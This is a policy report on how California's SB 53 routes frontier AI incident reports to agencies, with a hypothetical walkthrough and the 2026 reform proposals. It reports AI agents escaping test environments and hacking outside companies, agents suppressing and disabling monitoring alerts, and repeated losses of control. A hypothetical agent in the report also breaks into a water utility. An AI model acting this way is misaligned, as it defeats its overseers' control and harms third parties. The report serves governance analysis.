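# Routing of frontier AI incident reports to agencies able to act on them

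## From an AI incident to an official who can act

An AI incident report notifies a public authority that an artificial intelligence system has caused serious harm or behaved in a way that could lead to it. Until recently, such reporting was voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws requiring developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents, and the European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, describes the three state laws. Each law names an office to receive the reports, but someone else is usually responsible for stopping the harm, so a report can satisfy the law without reaching anyone who can help.

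### Developers and what can go wrong

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models using more computation than a threshold set in the state laws. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and a company qualifies once it starts training a model above the threshold.

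Outsiders have trouble telling which companies those are. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) lists OpenAI and xAI as the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026. The true number was probably higher, because companies publish less and less about how they build their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates such disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and disclosure about computing resources was among the weak areas, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index.

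Some frontier AI incidents begin when a person gets a model to help with something like a pathogen or a cyberattack. Others begin when someone steals a model's weights, which are the numerical parameters, set in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitoring or safeguards.

In the incidents that changed the debate in 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, left the environments where OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them and attacked outside websites and companies (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

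People call such an event a loss of control, a phrase with two senses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the strict definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Nothing that happened in 2026 comes close to that. In the wider sense, a loss-of-control incident is one in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer does not stop it in time. Governor Gavin Newsom meant the wider sense when he asked in September for reporting rules to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", since his examples were the recent hackings.

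For any kind of event, the developer tends to hold the best technical evidence, and sometimes the only evidence. It keeps logs of what users asked and what the model did, and can rerun the model to see whether the behaviour recurs. Customers mostly use a model through an online interface and see little besides its outputs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, starts from this imbalance. It explains that because the companies have much of the expertise, the law relies on them to disclose and on government bodies to check.

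A developer can see only part of an incident. If its model weights are stolen, it can document the theft but has no logs of what the thief does next. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the downstream effects of agents could be invisible to the companies that run them. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) describe warning signs scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and app makers. After an agent breaks into a system, the developer knows which commands the agent ran and the victim knows which machines behaved abnormally, so reconstructing the event takes information from both.

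### Six steps

Getting from an incident to a public response takes six steps: detection, the decision that the event is reportable, notification, triage, onward routing and action. A fictional case shows how these steps take up time. A developer called Larkfield sets an agent to look for bugs inside a sealed test network. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, the agent gets out of the network, finds a leaked password and logs in to a water utility's remote pump controls.

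Detection starts with software. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers: fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower ones that recheck whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. These layers generate many alerts, and people have to sort the real ones from the false. The layers also miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services, a broader category than safety incidents, in which people reported 38.3% of cases and automated monitors reported the rest. At Larkfield, the monitor raises an alert within the hour, but it is one of several hundred that weekend. An engineer opens it at ten on Monday and stops the agent.

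The company then decides, at least at first, whether the law covers the event, and the legal definitions exclude many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. Most of the incidents on SB 53's list involve a death, an injury or a catastrophe. According to the state, even the Hugging Face break-in fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

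The decision also affects the reporting clock, which is the time the law allows for a report, counted from a stated trigger such as discovery or awareness. These triggers can be ambiguous. Larkfield's lawyers conclude on Wednesday that an intrusion into pump controls is reportable even though no pump has stopped. It is unclear whether the company discovered the incident then, when its engineer read the alert, or when the monitor raised it.

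On Thursday Larkfield fills in the state's web form. Notification is the step that legislators regulate most closely, and an early notification inevitably lacks detail. The European Commission allows for this in its reporting template, in which the first report gives the likely cause and the definitive root cause can wait until the final report. Larkfield's form contains a date, a paragraph of description and an internet address. It does not name the utility, because nobody at Larkfield has worked out whose address it is.

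The office that receives the reports triages them, sorting them by urgency and credibility. Its workload depends on who may submit reports. The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), for instance, takes reports from both developers and the public through one portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists a filter against floods of spurious reports as a basic part of any reporting system. More than a year after SB 53 became law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed triage among the design choices California has to make. In the invented case, an officer reads the form on Friday morning and cannot tell from it whether the intrusion is over, so she calls Larkfield and learns that the agent had created a second account at the utility before the engineer stopped it.

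Larkfield's officer cannot close that account. Onward routing means passing a report to a body that can act on it, and it is quick only if someone has worked out beforehand which body that is. The law may leave this step optional. Under SB 53, officials "may" transmit reports to the federal government or to appropriate state agencies. A government can also open a reporting channel without arranging for anyone to act on the reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on their arrangements, has separate criteria for an official reporting channel, formal arrangements for referring incidents between institutions, and published records of how officials handled specific incidents. On Friday afternoon she sends the report to the state's cyber-defence unit, which traces the address and rings the utility.

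At six that evening the utility deleted the account and cut off remote access. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, action has two parts: containment, which stops the incident, and threat neutralisation, which removes the danger before containment measures are relaxed. Larkfield had done only some of this on Monday, since the second account remained after the agent was gone. The case took six days and sixteen hours from the first login to the end of remote access. Larkfield reported three days after its engineer read the alert, so it would have met a 15-day deadline with twelve days to spare.

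Technical guides to incident response have fewer steps. Gruetzemacher's list (detection, verification, response, recovery) closely follows a lifecycle that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote mainly for organisations handling incidents on their own computers. Notification, triage and onward routing are added because one organisation holds the evidence and another has the power to act. No engineer at the developer can speed up these added steps alone.

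### Recipients, responders and four powers

The recipient is the public body to which the law requires an incident report to be sent. A responder is a body with the legal power and practical means to stop or limit the harm. In the Larkfield case, the state emergency office is the recipient, and the cyber-defence unit and the utility are responders. One body can be both, such as a police force that receives a warning of an attack and can arrest the attacker. A health department can act on a pathogen but not on stolen weights, which are a matter for criminal investigators and perhaps intelligence services. No single recipient is therefore likely to be the right responder for every incident a frontier developer might have to report.

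The developer can often respond fastest because it can switch off its own model without asking anyone. Public bodies matter most when that is not enough because the weights have already left the developer's control, the damage has spread to other people's machines, or the company will not act. In November 2026, a panel advising the Californian government recommended an emergency shutdown power for cases where companies decline to contain systems that go awry, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

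Receiving a report does not by itself give an office any authority over the sender, and recipients differ widely in what else they may do. Four powers are worth keeping apart:

- to ask questions, and so get beyond the few lines of a first report;
- to warn others, such as the victim or another developer with the same weakness;
- to order a measure, such as disconnecting a system;
- to punish afterwards, by a fine or a lawsuit.

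Questions and warnings take little effort, and in the Larkfield case one question from the officer and a telephone call to the utility were enough. Secrecy can get in the way of warnings, because a useful one may expose a trade secret or reveal a vulnerability to other attackers. Under SB 53, officials must "strongly consider" such risks before they pass a report on.

The power to order a measure is the strongest of the four while harm is still under way, but California does not yet have it and would need legislation to create it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a recommendation that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, officials would need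 strong proof that a catastrophe was close at hand or that people were in real danger of losing control of the model, and they would have to choose the mildest measure that sufficed. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same week in November over cyberattacks by its agents, about four months after the Hugging Face break-in. Lawsuits come too late to help the victim of an attack in progress. They may make other developers more careful, but they may also make them slower to put incidents in writing.

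### Response and learning

Officials collect incident reports to learn from incidents as well as to respond to them. They use the reports to find common causes, count events and decide what rules to write. California's legislators wanted both response and learning. One of their findings in SB 53 is that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively"; another presents incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), on which the legislators drew, puts more emphasis on learning. Its reasons for reporting include continuous improvement and a narrower information gap between government and industry, though it also expresses the hope that regulators and companies will coordinate their countermeasures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the whole law as a means of generating evidence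 for future policy. Sidhu and colleagues find no consensus on what incident reports are for, and they trace differences between reporting forms to that disagreement.

Responders and analysts need different reports. Responders need to know immediately which system is affected and whom to call, even if the cause is unknown. Analysts need to know the cause but can wait for it. They also need candid reports, which people are less likely to give if they fear punishment. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System addresses this by taking reports confidentially. The Federal Aviation Administration can discipline pilots, so NASA, which cannot, runs the system on its behalf.

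The public AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) cautions that raw counts cannot distinguish more harmful systems from more widely used ones. Even a well-kept archive protects people only if someone changes a practice because of it, as Sidhu and colleagues also note.

Speed matters less when reports are used for learning. For an annual summary, a report on day 15 is as good as one on day two, though it would have been useless to the water utility. The exception is monitoring that tries to detect changes as they happen. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking AI harms much as epidemiologists track outbreaks, which requires reports in close to real time. It therefore recommends deadlines that scale with severity, from 24 hours for the gravest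 incidents to 15 days for the mildest. The Californian panel also recommended cutting the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, but this would help little unless someone receiving the reports is ready to respond.

### Four questions

Reporting regimes as different as a Californian web portal and a nuclear emergency desk can be compared by asking who must report, to whom, by when, and what the recipient can do next.

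A law may require reports from the developer alone or also from deployers, the organisations that use an AI system made by someone else. If it leaves out cloud providers or victims, it may leave out whoever saw the incident first. It may name one recipient or let the reporter choose among several. The deadline depends on when the reporting period starts as well as how long it lasts, so a short period that starts late can end after a long one that starts early.

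Statutes settle those three questions in a few lines. The last question covers the four powers, which a reader can look up, and the recipient's staff and contacts, which are harder to learn about from a law. For example, a reader would need to know whether anyone reads the portal at weekends, which agencies have agreed to take a referral, and who has the utility's telephone number.

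## California's 15-day reports to the Office of Emergency Services

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September, requires frontier developers to report any critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. How much this achieves depends on the rest of the act, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly and requires little of Cal OES once a report arrives.

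### What counts as a critical safety incident

Any of four events qualifies:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

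A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage. The act also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people could find in much the same form outside an AI model.

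Serious incidents can fall below these thresholds. Suppose an agent escapes its developer's control and wipes a clinic chain's records, causing $200 million in damage but harming no patients. The loss of control is not reportable because no one was injured, and the damage is a fifth of the catastrophic threshold. The company does not have to report the incident unless the agent also deceived its developer in a way that meets the last test. The state concluded that the July break-in at Hugging Face also fell below the thresholds.

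If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in the country, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES until someone died or was injured as a result. The theft would not count as a critical safety incident before then, so the 15-day period could not start. The developer would also have to learn that its own model had contributed to the death or injury, without any logs from the thief's machines.

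Legislators deliberately narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes that the bill's author had made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of incident to "those that actually result in harm". When Newsom signed the bill a few weeks later, the announcement from the Governor of California (2025) still described the new channel as a way to report "potential critical safety incidents". Anyone may use the channel to report potential incidents, but developers must report potential harm only in cases of deception.

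That makes deception the one item on the list that could give Cal OES an early warning, but it also leaves the most to the company's judgement. In early October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Legislators may have had exactly this kind of interference in mind, but it is reportable only if the agents used deception and their behaviour demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company judges both conditions first, and if it decides that either was not met, Cal OES may never learn that the question came up.

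### What a developer files

The 15-day reporting clock starts when the developer discovers the incident. The Assembly committee's synopsis gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", but its section-by-section summary has the correct trigger. The two dates can be far apart. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other companies disclosed a series of agent breakouts "often weeks or months after they occurred", and some only after independent researchers had found them. A company that discovers an incident ten weeks after it occurred still has 15 days to report it.

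Cal OES's form must include four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The reasons show which of the four definitions the company thinks applies, and the internal-use item shows whether the model may be one that nobody outside the company has seen. The act doesn't require the form to cover who the victim is, whether the incident is still going on, what the developer has done to stop it or whom to call, all of which a responder would want to know. The four items are a minimum, so Cal OES could add these questions without new legislation.

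The act also does not require a second report; a developer that learns more after filing "may" amend the first. If engineers work out on day 40 how an agent got past the controls, the company can leave its original report unchanged. For an analyst looking for common causes, this may be a more serious weakness than the 15-day deadline, because first reports often lack the cause.

The duty also has a little-noticed exception, since SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A contract for secret work might forbid the disclosure that the state requires, in which case the contract would prevail. Cities and counties cannot fill such gaps with their own rules, because the act overrides local regulation of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

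Members of the public, such as a victim or a researcher who noticed the incident first, can also file through the portal. Cal OES must review reports from frontier developers ("shall review") but can choose whether to review those from the public ("may review"). The act encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

### Summaries and employees

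Cal OES should also receive information before anything goes wrong. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million, must send it a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing. These summaries matter because the breakouts of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, and a law that covered only released products would have missed them.

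An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal use public. Legislators instead had summaries of these assessments go to Cal OES in confidence, where only staff "with a specific need to know the information" may see them. The clause that lets officials share documents with other parts of government mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries, so Cal OES has no express authority to pass on a summary, even if it contains alarming news.

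Employees have a separate reporting route that does not go through Cal OES. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they take concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. No one has to have suffered harm, so a safety engineer can lawfully warn the Attorney General about a danger that her employer has no duty to report.

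A whistleblower can use the Attorney General's existing general whistleblower hotline. According to the committee's analysis, existing law requires the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. This duty to refer is firmer than any that SB 53 places on those who handle a developer's report.

The act also requires the largest companies to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give monthly updates to anyone who uses it and, in most cases, share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. Late amendments to the bill removed contractors from these protections.

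### Inside Cal OES

The reporting portal is on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the state's cyber-defence hub, which belongs to Cal OES. The same page offers Californian public bodies free membership of the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where state and local governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks. If a rogue AI agent attacks a city government, the report arrives near people who already have a way to contact the city. That helps less if the victim is a private company, and hardly at all if the danger is a pathogen.

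In 2026 Newsom also told state agencies to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program to strengthen coordination across state government and prepare for AI-related cyber incidents, according to Crescenta Valley Weekly's *Governor Announces New AI Cyber Defense Program to Protect California's Critical Infrastructure*. The program could supply some of the contacts that SB 53 assumes exist, though again only for cyberattacks.

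Cal OES must review each developer's report, but SB 53 does not define a review, set a deadline for it, or specify the office's hours or staffing. After the review, Cal OES or the Attorney General "may transmit" the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list omits city police, county health departments, other developers with the same weakness, and victims. Cal OES may have general powers to warn others directly, such as a water utility, but SB 53 neither requires nor mentions such warnings.

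Much therefore depends on triage, one of the early choices that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect to shape how California manages AI risk "for years to come". They also want the state to make sure government gets enough information on serious incidents. Triage requires this information because an officer cannot rank reports by urgency if they do not show whether the harm has stopped.

One of that report's writers, Michael Chen, has since moved from the University of Oxford to Cal OES, so the office has at least one person who has thought about the problem in detail. The act provides no money for the reporting duties, which apply whether or not the state budget funds them, but its plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, is conditional on such funding.

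It is hard for outsiders to find out how many reports developers have filed, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act. The Legislature explained that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The first official figures should come in an annual report that Cal OES must send to the Legislature and the Governor, starting on 1 January 2027. A state register, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists due dates for the annual reports up to 2038 and shows none filed so far.

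The annual report will contain anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents Cal OES has reviewed. The act does not require it to state how many incident reports the office passed on, to whom, or how quickly. A low incident count would also be easy to misread. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) summarises the state's complaint, which says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of those events had to be reported to Cal OES unless somebody was injured or one of the other definitions applied.

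### Orders and penalties

SB 53 gives Cal OES only part of one of the four powers a recipient might have, the power to warn certain other officials. Cal OES can ask a developer questions, but the act does not oblige the developer to answer. It cannot inspect or fine a developer, or order it to suspend a model.

The act makes companies responsible for responding to incidents. Every large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A company that promised in its framework to isolate a misbehaving model and failed to do so would be breaking the law.

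Only the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer for failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or departing from its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A company with revenues below $500 million that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under this clause if it fails to do so.

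Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on older and broader law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Reuters describes claims under California's consumer protection law and a claim of public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with the public's safety or use of property. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to develop and test its models safely and to pay for its violations. According to the Associated Press, it also wants the company to give up profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General.

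The court has not yet tested these claims. If Bonta wins, he could obtain changes to OpenAI's testing that no official can demand under SB 53. The case also shows the value of being able to question a company. The figure of 80, which is higher than anything OpenAI had disclosed publicly, came from what the company told the Attorney General's office, even though the state accuses it of stonewalling the investigation.

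### Why an emergency agency

The act's findings explain why the state wants reports promptly, but the act never explains why they should go to an emergency agency. According to the committee's September analysis, the mechanism is meant to ensure that officials track and address severe events in good time. An office that handles earthquakes and wildfires is a natural choice if that is the aim.

A second reason may be that giving the reports to an existing office avoided the need for a new regulator. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the state's Government Operations Agency, and SB 53 was a deliberately lighter successor.

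Legislators also seem to have moved work to Cal OES as the bill developed. Amendments described in a July 2025 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had the Attorney General publish the yearly summary of incidents, but the final act gives that task to Cal OES. Even so, the act does not use an emergency agency's strengths. Developers must report an imminent threat to life to the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours, so the reports Cal OES receives on the 15-day clock are by design the less urgent ones.

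### The proposals of 2026

After the summer's breakouts, OpenAI published a framework on 16 September for disclosing such incidents itself, and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. This threshold for disclosure is lower than California's, but OpenAI set it and can change it.

Two days later, Newsom ordered the Government Operations Agency and Cal OES to recommend changes to state law by 16 November. CalMatters reports that he asked them how to widen the list of reportable incidents, bring in outside safety evaluators and require a "kill switch" for shutting a model down in an emergency. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 had included a kill switch and outside audits, and Wiener said he was glad to see his 2024 framework guiding policy in 2026.

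The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on the day of the deadline, and Newsom presented it in Washington on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it. They included Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on legal and regulatory systems for AI, according to Random Lengths News, a Californian newspaper. Its proposals on incidents fit together as follows:

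| Subject | SB 53 | Proposal of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 48 hours |
| Incidents covered | mostly actual death, injury or catastrophe | a wider range |
| Emergency shutdown | no state power to order one | immediate order, open to challenge in court |
| Protected whistleblowers | certain current employees | contractors and former employees as well |
| Outside checks | none required | licensed verifiers who give the state unredacted findings |

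The shorter deadline would do little alone, and the wider list of reportable incidents matters more. A 48-hour limit on the present list would bring faster reports of deaths, injuries and catastrophes, but still none of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The wider list would also give Cal OES many more reports to sort. A single company has already admitted to more than 80 losses of control. If each had required a report within two days, officers would have received a steady flow of brief, unfinished accounts, mostly of events the developer had already stopped. The proposal would therefore need triage rules at least as much as a shorter deadline.

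The shutdown power also depends on the reports, because officials would need strong proof to use it. A four-item form that arrives two weeks after an incident could not supply that proof. The proposed verifiers might, since they would test models throughout development and report to the state without the company editing their findings. According to UA.News, officials would have to lift an order once the immediate danger had passed. Cal OES would then have to investigate the incident, which it has had no duty to do before, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down.

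The best-known objection to such powers is Newsom's. In his 2024 veto message on SB 1047, he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but warned that the bill risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". The state has a lot at stake financially. California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

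Business groups resisted even SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it in 2025, while the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues support the law but caution more generally that governments may lock in policies that do not work if they respond too early.

These arguments apply most strongly to the report's more ambitious ideas, such as a power to cap the use of AI systems to design their own successors. They apply less to incident reports, since a company that already investigates its agents' escapes spends little more by telling the state about them. A 48-hour rule poses a more practical problem, because early reports are often wrong and a company that fears a lawsuit may put as little as possible into them. California could reduce that problem by requiring a short first notice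 and a full report later, instead of just allowing companies to amend their reports, as it does now. Industry reactions have not all been hostile. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, who worked on the Carnegie report before joining the company, welcomed the panel's work on independent evaluation.

None of the recommendations is binding, and each needs legislation. CalMatters reports that lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January and to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority" into law, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He will have to do so without Wiener, who wrote both earlier bills and has won a seat in Congress.

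## California's 24-hour duty to warn police or a public safety agency

SB 53 sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that learns a critical safety incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which the developer chooses. If it chooses well, the report goes straight to an agency that can respond. However, the rule covers only events that already meet the act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so it compels very few warnings before someone gets hurt.

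### What the developer has to work out

The provision, which the legal database CounselStack reproduces, describes the recipient only as "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, including any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It does not specify which agency should be told about which danger. If a user is planning an attack, the police with jurisdiction may be those where he lives, those where he plans to strike, or both, and neither place has to be in California. The act also does not set a channel or minimum content for these disclosures. The four items on Cal OES's form apply only to reports sent to Cal OES, so a company could argue that a message to a police department's general inbox counts as disclosure.

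Cal OES may never hear about the emergency. The 15-day duty is "subject to" the 24-hour duty, which could mean that the developer owes both reports or that the 24-hour report replaces the 15-day one. Under either reading, the developer does not have to tell Cal OES within 24 hours. If it tells only the police, the incident will be missing from the state's annual figures.

The 24 hours start when the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk, which can be well after it discovers the incident itself, and the act does not define "imminent". The act requires Cal OES to review incident reports but requires nothing of the agency that receives the 24-hour warning.

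### A biological plot in another state

Suppose that at 4 p.m. on a Thursday, a reviewer at Larkfield, the hypothetical developer whose agent broke into a water utility, opens an account that the company's software has flagged. Over three weeks, a man in Ohio has used the model to solve problems in growing a dangerous bacterium. By noon on Friday, a staff biologist has confirmed that the model's answers would work and go well beyond textbook material. The man has mentioned a crowded building and "next week". Larkfield has his email address, the name on his payment card and an IP address that places him near Dayton.

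| Whom Larkfield could call | What they could do that day | Where the call could stall |
|---|---|---|
| Police near Dayton | Find the man, question him, ask a judge for a search warrant | The officer on duty cannot judge the biology, and Larkfield has no street address |
| FBI | Identify him, send specialists in biological weapons, bring in local police | A public tip line takes the call and does not see its urgency |
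| Ohio's health department | Ask hospitals and laboratories to look out for early cases | It cannot search a house, and may hesitate to raise an alarm without a patient or a sample |
| Police in Larkfield's home city | Take a statement and contact colleagues in Ohio | They have no jurisdiction over a suspect in Ohio |
| Cal OES | Send the report to the federal government | The report arrives through a web portal, and no deadline applies to the review |

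The FBI is the best agency to call first, because making a biological weapon is a federal crime and each FBI field office has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction. Larkfield should probably also call the health department, because agents who want to watch a suspect quietly may be slow to tell doctors about him. Some agencies have 24-hour desks, but the act does not direct developers to them.

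Even the right agency can fail to pass a warning to the office that needs it. In January 2018, a caller told the FBI's public tip line about a young man who killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, the following month. The FBI later admitted that the tip never reached its Miami office. A developer that already knows the coordinator in each field office could contact them directly instead of using the tip line.

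The call may also be delayed inside Larkfield, where someone has to rule out that the man is a student or a novelist. Police will then want to read the conversations. Federal law lets communications providers disclose the contents of messages in an emergency that threatens life, but a cautious lawyer might spend Friday afternoon checking that this covers a chatbot.

### Whether the act covers the plot

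Larkfield probably has no legal duty to call anyone, because the plot is not yet a critical safety incident. Nobody has stolen the model's weights or lost control of the model, and the deception category concerns a model that deceives its developer. The remaining category requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and none has occurred yet. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a law firm's guide, mentions biological attacks among the legislators' reasons for passing the act, but neither reporting deadline would start to run while such an attack was still in preparation.

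The duty might not apply even after the man released the bacterium. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a company with only three patients to report could argue that no such risk had materialised. A broader reading would count any harm from an attack capable of killing more than 50 people. This reading fits a 24-hour rule better, because a warning sent after more than 50 casualties would come too late for most of the victims, but the wording is ambiguous.

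The duty fits best when an incident has already hurt someone and is still going on. If an agent outside its developer's control had injured one hospital patient and still had access to the hospital's network, the developer would have to tell an authority within 24 hours. An incident in the deception category could trigger the duty without an injury if the model's behaviour put people in imminent danger.

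### The ban before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Without a legal duty, each company decides when to call the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which software flags a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the more serious cases go to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

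An earlier version of this process produced no warning before one of Canada's worst school shootings. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 in British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then five students and an educator at the secondary school, before committing suicide. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over scenarios involving gun violence. According to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026), staff debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided that the case did not meet the threshold for doing so. OpenAI banned the account and told no one outside the company.

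OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*. By then the company had also found the shooter's second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

SB 53 was not yet law in June 2025, but it would probably have made no difference even if it had been. Nobody had been hurt at that point. The later shooting killed far fewer than 50 people, and the act does not count a shotgun attack by a human user among catastrophic dangers. The word "imminent" would have been another obstacle, because OpenAI saw no imminent planning in June 2025 and the attack came eight months later. A company can apply an imminence test honestly and still miss someone who takes months to act.

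It is hard to know what a call would have achieved. Local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker, and the gaming platform Roblox had also banned an account, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). Officers who saw the chats might have looked at all of this together, or they might have made one inconclusive visit.

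OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting that the criteria no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. That promise may matter as much as the looser criteria, because OpenAI would know in advance whom to call, while SB 53 leaves developers to work that out during the emergency.

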